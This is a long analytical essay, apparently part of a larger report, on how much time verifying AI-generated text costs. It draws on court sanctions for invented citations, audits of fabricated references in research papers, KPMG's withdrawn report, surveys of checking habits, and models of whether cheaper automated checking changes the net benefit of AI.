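Outside experiments, where researchers know which answers are wrong, an error enters the record only if somebody notices it and writes it down. Court decisions and audits of published papers therefore show where checking failed, but not how often it succeeded or how long it took. Researchers can survey people about their checking habits and the time they spend, although people may not remember either accurately.

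### Invented cases in court

The best-known count of AI errors in court is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported a total of 712 decisions around the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The database listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, according to Vaquill AI, a legal technology vendor. Of the October total, 1,492 came from the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day between May and October, about as fast as in the first months of the year.

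The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. According to Charlotin, the lawyers had trouble finding federal cases with their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When their opponents questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and gave the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Reading the full opinions would have been a sensible check if the lawyers had looked for them in a source other than ChatGPT.

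Hicks reported in November 2026 that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers. *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that a US federal appeals court, citing the database in February 2026, gave a smaller figure of 239 cases for American lawyers alone.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Small firms also make up much of the profession, so these shares don't show that they are more careless. Comparing them with large firms would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group produces. Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing.

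Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. Some lawyers used several tools, so the professional ones may not have caused every error. Still, these cases are a reason not to assume that output from a grounded legal tool needs no checking.

The same missing denominator makes the trend hard to interpret. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the number of bad ones doubled, the failure rate would fall by a third, but the database would still show more bad filings. AI use is rising. Hicks cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

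The count also depends on detection, because a case enters the database only if a judge or an opponent looks up the citation and the court then writes about it. If more courts started running automated checks, the total could rise even as filings improved. The database also can't show how well checkers work, because if the litigator's citation checker found two invented cases and she removed them, Charlotin would have nothing to record.

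It does show that many people don't look up whether a case exists, even though doing so is free and takes a minute or two. The time and expense of checking therefore don't explain these failures well. In many of the court orders, Pfefferkorn found the simpler explanation that the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could make things up. A faster checker would help such a lawyer only if it ran automatically.

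Penalties may do little to encourage people without lawyers to check AI output. US courts fined at least 24 such litigants between mid-2023 and early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Pfefferkorn had already counted 160 US cases involving them by October 2025.

### Invented references in research papers

Researchers can calculate a failure rate for scientific papers, because they can search whole collections instead of waiting for someone to complain. The study behind Yin's estimate of 147,000 invented references, mentioned earlier, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It worked in three steps:

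1. A program searched for each title in an index built from two large research catalogs, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that the program had misread. Another search then left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if there was a clear match, or if several papers had cited the same title.

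Some real references fail every lookup, so the researchers didn't treat each failure as an invention. The share of failures had been stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they attributed the later increase to AI:

share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before ChatGPT

This method avoids much of the false-alarm problem that affects checkers of individual papers. Books missing from the indexes, for example, should raise both shares about equally and cancel out. But the method can't identify which references are invented.

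| Collection | References examined | Share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers, 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

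The figure of 147,000 for the year is extrapolated from the trend up to August. The increase might have had another cause, such as a change in what researchers cite, but it was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. Models have improved since 2025, so current rates may differ.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A journal therefore can't solve the problem by rejecting a few obviously fake papers.

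It also means that a journal has to screen many good references to find a bad one. At the rate for PubMed Central, about one reference in 370 is invented. RefChecker, which caught nearly every bad reference in Badalova and Mayr's test, would flag nearly 190 sound references for each invented one if it performed the same way. The AI agent that Janse van Rensburg tested would wrongly flag fewer than two but leave roughly 30 references unresolved. RefChecker would therefore be useless to most journals, but the agent might be practical.

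Yin also found that arXiv papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and that papers by small teams had higher rates of invented references. This study has the denominator that the court records lack, so the difference is real. Less experienced authors may find it harder to recognize a fake reference in their field, and a small team has fewer people who might notice one. Both groups may also use AI more.

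### What the existing safeguards catch

Human review catches few invented references. arXiv's moderators, who use some automated screening tools, reject papers with invented references more often than other papers, but Yin estimates that 79% of invented references still get through. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, so the papers they reject probably have other faults too.

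Journals don't do much better. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85% of the invented references were still there after authors, referees and editors had all had a chance to notice them. The highest-impact journals had lower rates than the rest, but among the broad middle group of journals the rate didn't consistently fall as impact rose.

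Major conferences also give reviewers little guidance on checking citations. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences in AI and human-computer interaction. Only ICLR encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and none of the six explained how to judge whether a citation supports the claim attached to it.

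Automatic lookups could catch many invented references, but they may become less reliable. Once a paper with an invented reference is online, Google Scholar can create an entry for the nonexistent work, and Yin found a growing number of such entries. A checker that accepts any title in the index would then accept the same invented reference in later papers. The study's own rule accepts titles that several papers have cited, so it may also miss invented references that have already spread.

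None of these records shows how many hours automated checking saves. To find out, a journal or court would have to time its staff before and after introducing a checker, and count the errors that still got through. The AI conference AAAI has used AI reviews on a large scale, but the audit described earlier checked whether the sources cited in those reviews were real, not how long the human reviewers worked.

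The closest evidence on reviewers' time is an experiment by Chen and others, cited by Fang and colleagues, in which help from ChatGPT reduced the mental load of reviewing papers but did not significantly reduce the time it took or improve the reviews. ChatGPT helped with reviewing in general, so a tool that only checks citations might do better. Fang and colleagues also cite evidence that AI assistance can affect the scores reviewers give and which papers get accepted, so a conference that adopted such a tool would need to measure those effects as well as reviewers' time.

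### KPMG's report on AI agents

Consulting firms have no public record of errors like Charlotin's, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, published an analysis of the report's 45 citations in June 2026. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI* quotes its results:

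- Five citations pointed accurately to real sources.
- Another 28 had paraphrased titles or partly invented details for a real source.
- The other 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

The report also made false claims about real organizations. It described Sara, an assistant from the airline Emirates, as a chatbot that could change bookings by itself. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 that can't do this. Swiss Federal Railways denied that its passengers plan trips with an AI tool that optimizes their carbon footprint. UBS, Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed what the report said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

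KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* quotes a spokesperson saying that the firm expects staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that the authors used an AI search tool carelessly and that the tool reported examples of AI agents where there were none. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system was involved or how much of the work it did.

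Looking up the references would have been the easiest way to find that something was wrong. Forty of the 45 did not accurately identify a source, far more than ordinary typing errors would explain. But that check alone could have made things worse, because an assistant might have corrected the 28 titles and left the false claims in place above a tidier reference list.

Comparing each claim with its source would have been more useful. A careful reader should have noticed that Emirates's own description of Sara included nothing about changing bookings. At ten minutes a citation, checking all 45 would have taken seven and a half hours, which is little time for a KPMG report. An automated support checker could have shortened the work, but neither a person nor a program would have had a source to read for the 12 vague citations.

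A second model that read only the text would probably have found less. The claim that a large bank uses AI agents to advise investors is quite plausible, and nothing else in the report contradicted it. With web access, the model might have noticed that it could find no evidence for the claim, but it might also have found the same pages, read them just as loosely, and repeated the original mistake.

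The most reliable check would have been to ask the companies. An email to UBS's press office before publication could have settled the matter, since UBS knew what its own systems did. None of the three tools contacts companies. Even a perfect citation checker can't always confirm a company's internal practices, because they may not appear in any public document.

The case doesn't show whether KPMG skipped the checking because it cost too much. The firm's guidelines required it, but the public accounts don't show whether anyone tried. The errors created work for GPTZero, the *Financial Times* and the companies, which all had to examine the claims. By then the false claims had also reached ChatGPT and Gemini, according to InternetUA, so people who never saw the report may have relied on them.

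The Next Web reports that KPMG's competitor EY withdrew a report with apparently fake footnotes, and that South Africa withdrew its national AI policy over problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* describes similar errors at PwC. These documents were public and prominent, so outsiders had a reason to examine them. Outsiders can't examine a firm's internal memos, and a few famous cases don't show how common such errors are.

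### How many people say they check

Survey estimates of how many people check AI output vary widely. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and found that 84.6% checked AI answers against outside sources. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work people do when an AI system doesn't suit their language, culture or internet connection.

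That figure is probably too high, because anyone who named at least one source counted as checking, however rarely they used it. The typical user named only one source, and Google was the most common. A quick search might catch an invented fact, but it would not show whether a court opinion supports the litigator's argument. The sample was also young, well educated and recruited largely through social media.

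Among people who complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of everyone else. People with slow or weak internet connections were somewhat less likely to check, perhaps because looking something up uses the same connection, but that difference could be due to chance.

Of the people who described on Reddit how they used AI for legal problems, only 17.3% mentioned an independent check, according to *Credible, Not Always Correct*. Much of the gap between this figure and the survey's 85% is probably due to method. The survey asked about checking directly, which encourages people to say yes, while Reddit users telling a story may have left out checks they had made. The true share probably lies between these figures, and it must depend on how much is at stake.

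Fifteen of the 153 Reddit accounts (9.8%) described putting the same question to several models. One person spoke of making them "argue with each other". This is an informal version of second-model review, and it is also less effective when the models make the same mistakes.

In about 30 cases, people asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice. Posts in technology forums received an average of 38 replies, compared with 2.5 in legal forums. Across all the forums, only 1.5% of human replies mainly offered a professional's perspective. The users who received the most feedback therefore often got it from people with no legal training.

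John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*. Although 81.6% knew that submitting an invented case could put them in contempt of court, 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Of those surveyed, 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

In a survey of Indian law students, those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that people start checking after a bad experience. But differences in checking could also explain who had seen invented citations, because a student who rarely checks will rarely discover that a citation is fake. Some of those who reported never seeing one may have used several without knowing it. The survey questioned students only once, so it can't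 separate the two explanations, and its convenience sample may not represent Indian law students as a whole.

### What reviewers skip

Experienced researchers also check selectively. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers who had reviewed papers. The interviewees generally trusted citations unless something looked wrong, and concentrated on those that mattered most to the paper's argument. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations but only three to five that were truly important.

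Checking only some citations is a reasonable way to use limited time. By 2024 the average paper at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, cited more than 80 works. Checking each citation for ten minutes would take a reviewer over 13 hours. Submissions to the AI conference AAAI also rose from 1,994 in 2015 to 23,680 for its 2026 meeting. But selective checking leaves most citations unread, and an error in a background citation can spread to later papers if their authors copy it.

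In the survey, reviewers named these obstacles:

| Obstacle to checking citations | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact statement in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |

Tools could help with some of these obstacles more than others. When asked what they wanted from a tool, 35.5% of the reviewers mentioned finding the exact supporting passage. Only 7.4% mentioned checking that the source exists, which is the check programs do best. A passage finder would address the second most common obstacle and probably save some time, but it would not give reviewers access to a paywalled paper and might not help much with an unfamiliar subject.

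Clearer instructions might also change what reviewers do. Reviewers who were more aware of guidance on citations said they checked more citations and put more effort into checking them. This doesn't prove that guidance works, because careful people may be more likely to read the guidelines, but adding a paragraph would take a conference almost no effort.

The survey is better evidence of what makes checking difficult than of how common each difficulty is. Only about 3.5% of the people invited completed it, and those with strong views on citations may have been more likely to respond. Fang and colleagues asked how thoroughly people checked and how much effort they made, but not how long it took.

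### How long people say it takes

Surveys that do ask about time tend to come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In 2025 BetterUp, a coaching company, and researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,150 full-time workers in the United States. About 40% said they had received poor AI-generated work from a colleague in the past month, and they estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance, although it was the colleague who had saved time by using AI.

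In a survey published in January 2026 by Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, workers lost nearly 40% of the time AI saved them to correcting, rewriting and checking its output. If that is right, they would keep about six of every ten hours saved. That loss is substantial, but it doesn't support the claim that the net gain is often negligible. The figure also includes rewriting as well as checking, and better citation checkers would do little to reduce the time people spend improving dull or unsuitable prose.

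People's own estimates can be wrong even about whether AI saves time. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers using the tools of that time believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Programming is different from writing legal memos, and the tools have improved much since then. But if people can misjudge how long a task took, they may also misjudge how long they spent checking. A firm that wants to know whether an automated checker saves time would learn more by timing a few dozen memos with and without it than by asking its lawyers.

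## Whether cheaper checking weakens the argument

Suppose AI saves the litigator three hours on a memo and she spends two and a half hours checking it, for a net gain of half an hour. An automated checker that cut her checking time by 60%, to one hour, would quadruple her net gain to two hours.

More generally, if checking uses up a share s of the time saved, a tool that removes a share r of the checking multiplies the net gain by

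1 + r × s ÷ (1 − s)

In the example, s is five-sixths and r is 0.6, which gives a factor of four. Workers in Workday's survey lost only about 40% of the time AI saved them, so removing 60% of that loss would multiply their net gain by 1.4. A checker therefore helps most when verification cancels nearly all the benefit of AI. If Yuvaraj is right that the net value is often negligible, that is a good reason to improve the checkers, and his argument weakens as they improve.

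The calculation assumes that the quicker check catches as many errors as the slower one. When it doesn't, a formula from Lijo gives the price at which the saving stops being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

Suppose the checker saves the litigator an hour and a half per memo but misses two more errors in every 100 memos. It saves time overall only if those errors take less than 75 hours each, on average, to deal with. A wrong date in an internal memo would take far less, but a sanctions hearing followed by a malpractice claim could take more.

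### The premises one at a time

The argument rests on the premise that errors in AI text look like correct text. A checker doesn't change how the text reads, but it gives the reader evidence other than its appearance. When a checker flags an invented case, the litigator learns of an error that skimming could not have revealed. The premise still holds for errors the checker misses.

The next premise is that anyone who relies on the text must check it. This could mean that they need good grounds for believing it, some of which a well-tested tool can supply. It could also mean that they must examine it themselves, which no tool can do for them, however accurate it is. Much of the disagreement about professional duties is over which of these meanings applies.

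Faster checking most directly affects the premise that checking takes nearly as much time as the AI saves. This premise can be tested by measurement, and some results are encouraging, such as the 49% review burden in *The Checking Problem*. But the time saved by automated checking has to cover the time spent on false alarms, spot checks and testing the tool.

The argument concludes that AI often has little net value for one person checking one output. Easier checking could make AI worth using for each memo, but AI could still have little net value for a firm or a court system if people produce many more memos as a result, or if the person who saves time is not the one who checks.

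### The case that the problem is temporary

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will start attaching machine-verified checklists to their documents. For a blog post, Claude, Gemini and GPT might each mark whether the factual claims are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new. Someone requesting a legal memo would also ask for a way to verify it, as programmers ask for tests along with code. Cunningham expects model verification to help most where checking takes people a lot of work, which is where the verification-cost argument is strongest.

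Cunningham also sketches a model in which cheap writing and cheap checking make each other more valuable. Someone has n ideas of unknown value and can pay c to learn what any one of them is worth. The best policy is to stop at the first idea worth at least a threshold σ, or to take the best one if none reaches it. The expected gain, after paying for the checks, is

gain = ∫₀^σ [1 − F(t)ⁿ] dt

where F(t) is the probability that an idea is worth no more than t, and σ is the value at which one more check is just worth its cost.

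For example, suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. If a check costs 0.125, having ten ideas instead of two raises the expected gain from 0.46 to 0.50. If a check costs 0.02, it raises the gain from 0.63 to 0.79. The eight extra ideas add nearly four times as much at the lower cost. A firm that measures only the hours its checker saves would miss this benefit.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus goes further and argues that people should not be checking AI output at all. In Monperrus's view, review works only when the author and the reviewer work at similar speeds. An AI system can draft fifty papers in the few hours a careful reader needs to evaluate one. Reviewers who can't keep up check less carefully and eventually approve everything. Monperrus's rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and the proposed remedy is automated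 verification for AI-written papers.

This view shares much of the verification-cost argument but leads to a different conclusion. If people can't check everything, that is a reason to automate, but it doesn't make the automated checks good enough. The view also leaves out arrangements in which people read only what a checker flags, plus a sample of the rest.

The practitioner's critique in Slaw is aimed at the legal version of the argument. Besides the lack of timing data, it objects that Yuvaraj:

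- gives one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court, although their tasks and risks are different;
- tests the value of AI partly on general-purpose chatbots, which no lawyer should use for legal research;
- relies on old studies of made-up output and treats the technology as if it had stopped improving;
- compares AI with an ideal lawyer, when many real ones copy citations from old briefs without reading the cases.

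The critique's strongest point is about tasks. A lawyer who asks for a first draft of a contract clause and then edits it has much less to look up than one who asks for a research memo, so an average across both tasks would not describe either one. But the critique has little data of its own. It mentions a study of firms using these tools but gives no timings, and it repeats one vendor's claim to have eliminated hallucinations. The tests of grounded legal tools give good reason to doubt that claim.

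Another argument in the critique is that checking has always been part of a lawyer's job, which affects how to read the net-value equation. Suppose the litigator would have spent an hour and a half reading the cases even if she had found them herself. Then the AI didn't save her that time. It saved an hour and a half of other work and added an hour of checking. The net gain is still half an hour, but most of what looked like verification time is ordinary legal research.

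A British lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that invented cases do create extra work. Someone who looks up a case from a textbook will find it, but someone looking for an invented one may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist. This is a fair point about research with chatbots, but checking whether a case exists is what programs now do best. The lawyer also said that much of the burden lies in what the AI left out, and a better citation checker would help less with that.

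### Rules that require a person to check

A professional may have to check in person even if a tool would do it better. American courts and bar associations have been writing such duties into their rules:

- The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, as Williams explains.
- The New York Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) permits AI in court papers and offers judges a model rule. Where a judge adopts it, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review" the paper and "independently ensure" that it contains nothing made up. The policy took effect on June 1.
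- Connecticut's judges issued a requirement in June 2026 that lawyers and people representing themselves independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators could lose their cases.
- The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, include a guideline on diligence and verification.
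- The federal appeals court in Denver now requires human review of all filings that use AI, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*.

California will soon go further. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces a law that bars court papers from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified" and forbids attorneys to delegate the practice of law to AI. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026). Pennsylvania is also considering whether to require verification of AI-generated citations, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

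Such rules can set a minimum on the time a person must spend verifying AI output. If the litigator's court required her to read every case she cites, and the reading took two hours, her net gain in the invented example would be at most one hour, even with a perfect checker. But the minimum depends on how the rule is worded, and courts can change the wording if they come to trust the tools.

Williams lists five things a lawyer can do when checking is costly:

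1. Decline the task.
2. Do the task without the AI tool.
3. Split the task up, and use the tool only for parts where she knows how reliable it is and can verify the output.
4. Use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
5. Use the tool, verify what she can, and accept the remaining risk.

She may not rely on the output without any review. When checking takes less effort, she can fully verify the output for more tasks, and she leaves less unverified when she accepts some risk. She is also less likely to have to decline a task or give up the tool. So the duty is compatible with easier checking, as long as the rule lets her choose how she verifies.

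A written duty to check AI output doesn't guarantee that anyone checks it. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The policy didn't specify how much verification the tool and the task required.

### Correctness and accountability

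Some writers argue that a person must stand behind a claim whether or not it is correct. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, state this as a condition on scientific claims:

claim presented as warranted ⟹ human-controlled verification complete, and at least one person responsible

This condition is the same however much of the work a machine did. An unverified claim can be true, and a researcher can complete the verification and still be wrong. Being responsible for a claim means being able to explain the evidence for it, defend the claim and withdraw it if necessary.

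In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) treat the cost of verification and the ability to transfer responsibility as separate properties of a task. They expect firms to buy the whole service from outside when checking is cheap and responsibility is easy to transfer, and to keep review and sign-off in-house when either condition fails. A firm can also divide the work, for example by buying document extraction while its own professionals sign the audit. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory but have no data to support it. It does explain why the litigator's firm might buy a citation checker and still make her sign the brief.

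But accountability supports the verification-cost argument only if it takes time, and putting a name on a document takes a few seconds. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report on the civil courts of England and Wales, shows how a court system could ask for the name alone. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, most documents would need no declaration about AI as long as they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility. But lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial.

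Under a system like that, the named lawyer would largely decide how much to check, and a reliable tool could greatly reduce the amount. Stoyanov and Ilieva ask for more, since their responsible person must understand the main steps of the evidence. They don't require her to repeat every technical operation, so a tool could do some of the work, but she would still need time to understand the argument well enough to defend it.

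### Whether a tested tool can meet part of the duty

Opinion 512 already allows lawyers to check less when they have good reason to trust a tool, and prior experience with a tool built for legal work may be such a reason. In the opinion's example, a lawyer with many contracts to summarize tests the tool on a smaller set, finds the summaries accurate and doesn't review all the rest by hand.

The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this guidance wrong because vendors keep changing their models and settings, so last month's experience may not apply today, and because a lawyer who has never noticed an invented case may not have looked. According to the article, a test on a subset can justify only limited triage or a first pass. In its view, any reliance on the summaries should be based on a recent test of the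 same tool on the same kind of documents, and should reflect the risks of the matter.

Lijo found that an outdated belief about a tool's reliability can lead a reviewer to miss errors, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. When the model assumed that drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it used the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs rather than none.

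A handful of clean results is also too few. Suppose a firm has summaries of 2,000 contracts, and a lawyer checks 300 of them at random without finding a mistake. She has avoided 85% of the checking, but by the rule for clean checks, about 1% of the 1,700 summaries she hasn't read, or 17, could still be wrong. That is a good tradeoff for a routine inventory, but perhaps not if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

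Courts have accepted this kind of evidence before. For more than a decade they have allowed technology-assisted review, in which software finds the relevant documents in a large collection. Williams says its reliability is measurable because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. A brief is different because one invented citation can bring sanctions. If a checker left one bad citation in every 1,000, about 4% of briefs with forty citations would contain at least one.

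A tool could probably now do most of the work of checking that citations exist. New York's model rule mainly addresses made-up material, and a search of an official database doesn't depend on the AI that wrote the brief. The lawyer would still have to review the paper itself. Checking that a citation supports the claim it's cited for is harder. Williams cites a 2026 benchmark by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson in which the most sensitive detector found 83% of the errors planted in legal briefs but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases but not misrepresented ones.

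California's law may leave some room for such tools. *SB 574* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill that required attorneys to have "personally read and verified" each citation. An amendment agreed at the time would have let them certify that an attorney under their supervision had read the cases. The final text requires personal verification but no longer mentions reading. A lawyer might argue that she can verify a citation by reading the passage a tool finds, but a court could reasonably disagree. TypeLaw, which sells software that links citations to their sources, still advises attorneys to pull and read every case.

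### More output to check

Cheaper checking may encourage people to produce more, and then total checking time need not fall. With the invented figures, ten memos a week used to take 25 hours to check. At one hour each, 25 memos take just as long. The growth in output that cancels the saving is

break-even growth = time per check before ÷ time per check after

which here is 2.5.

A firm at this point spends as long on checking as before but may still be better off. A memo saves three hours only if somebody would otherwise have written it by hand. If nobody would have written the other 15, they are worth having only if their contents justify the hour each takes to check.

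Output can grow much faster than checking speeds up. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites a study of papers that report simple statistical associations in a US health database. Their publication rate rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. To check them all in the same total time, reviewers would have to check each paper about 47 times faster.

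But making more checks doesn't always take more time overall. In the example based on Cunningham's model, someone with ten ideas makes about two checks on average when each costs 0.125, and about 4.5 when each costs 0.02, yet the total cost falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The volume reply therefore depends on how many more checks people make when each one costs less, and nobody seems to have measured this for legal or business writing.

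Faster checks can also lead people to spend longer on each output. In Lijo's model, with the costs used earlier, a worker whose drafts are wrong 1% of the time should check each one for about 0.8 minutes if an error takes five minutes to find. If finding an error takes half as long, the worker should check for about 2.1 minutes, because each minute of checking is now more likely to find an error. The share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 0.85% to 0.42%. When 10% of drafts are wrong, the same improvement cuts checking from about 12 minutes to eight. Judged by checking time alone, the first case would look like a failure, even though fewer errors go out.

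When reviewers have no spare hours, extra output reduces the share they check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) expresses this as

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (k × G)

where m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume, V is the reviewer time available, k is the human time needed per output and G is the number of outputs. Suppose machines can do 60% of the checking, reviewers have 20 hours and each memo needs an hour of human attention. With 40 memos, 80% of the checking gets done. With 80 memos, 70% does. The pressure disappears only if machines can do all of it.

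*Queue & AI* (2026) adds that a backlog changes how reviewers behave. Every minute spent on one draft delays the others, so a busy team should review only the riskier drafts and let more of the rest through unread. But a more effective review tool makes it worthwhile to review drafts that the team would otherwise have skipped. To see which effect is larger, a firm should count unreviewed drafts as well as reviewers' hours.

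### Testing the checker

A person who can't trust the writing model without a check has the same problem with the checking model, a point Williams makes about using one AI tool to score another. The checks have to end somewhere, usually with people labeling a set of examples by hand.

That labeling takes a lot of time, but a firm can spread the time over many documents. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and the firm wants to be 95% confident that its checker misses fewer than 5% of the errors. Even if the checker catches every error in the test, the test must include about 59 errors, so people must label nearly 1,200 claims. At ten minutes each, that takes almost 200 hours. If the checker then saves an hour and a half per memo, the firm recovers that time after about 130 memos. Over 2,000 memos, the test adds about six minutes per memo.

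The cost of testing is harder to recover if the tool changes often. A firm that writes 50 memos between updates would never break even if it repeated the full test after every update. Williams warns that a model's performance can shift even when its name stays the same, and that changes in the law can make an unchanged tool's answers outdated. A small firm could rerun a shorter test, but would learn less from it.

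Adding layers of checking can cost little. If each layer tests a sample of the one below and costs a tenth as much, even an endless series costs only 11% more than the first layer. The bigger problem is that the last layer consists of human labels, which are sometimes wrong, and experts disagree about the right answer to some legal questions.

Sharing test results would further reduce the hours spent on testing. Williams writes that current guidance calls for individual legal aid programs to work out their own error rates, and each test starts from scratch. If 100 small firms each ran the 200-hour test, they would spend 20,000 hours in total. A public body could spend 2,000 hours on one better test and share the results. It would have to report them for particular tasks and jurisdictions, because a checker that works on federal case citations may do badly on state regulations. New York's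 court system already approves AI tools for its own staff, but its approval covers only technological safety, not whether a tool suits a particular legal task.

The regress therefore need not add much work for large users or for users who share tests, but it remains a serious objection for a lawyer working alone with a frequently updated tool.

### Who keeps the time saved

The litigator's net gain doesn't count the time her readers spend checking her work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI saves her two hours after checking, but five colleagues each spend half an hour checking the memo because they don't know what she checked. That adds up to two and a half hours, so the firm loses half an hour. If each citation led them straight to the relevant passage, and checking took them only ten minutes each, the firm would gain an hour and ten minutes. These figures assume that they wouldn't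 have checked a memo she had written herself.

Ma points out that such small differences add up because every reader repeats the work. Even a slight change in how easy a text is to verify affects how much time they all spend. A developer who wanted to reduce total human time would design tools for the readers as well as for the person who pays for the software.

Readers could also reuse someone else's check. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes structured records that show a claim, its evidence, its limits and who has validated it, so that later users can see which parts a person has already approved. This could work well among colleagues who trust one another. Opposing counsel would have no reason to accept the litigator's word, but they could cheaply run their own automated check, which was not possible when every check took a lawyer's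 time.

People who submit AI output may have little reason to check it first. In the cURL open-source project, AI-generated reports made up about 20% of the security reports submitted in 2025, and only about 5% of all reports were valid, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. The maintainer considered dropping the cash rewards that attracted these reports. A better filter would have left the project with fewer reports to read, but it would not have given senders a reason to check their reports before submitting them. Fees, penalties and limits on submissions can do that, even when checking still takes a lot of work.

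### Judgments without a source

All of these savings require something to check the output against. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval can show what a source says but not whether the model reasoned well about it, and that no current method can verify the habits of judgment a model learned in training. That is too strong, because using a second model to check the first does catch some bad reasoning in proofs and research designs. But the difficulty is real for questions on which competent people disagree.

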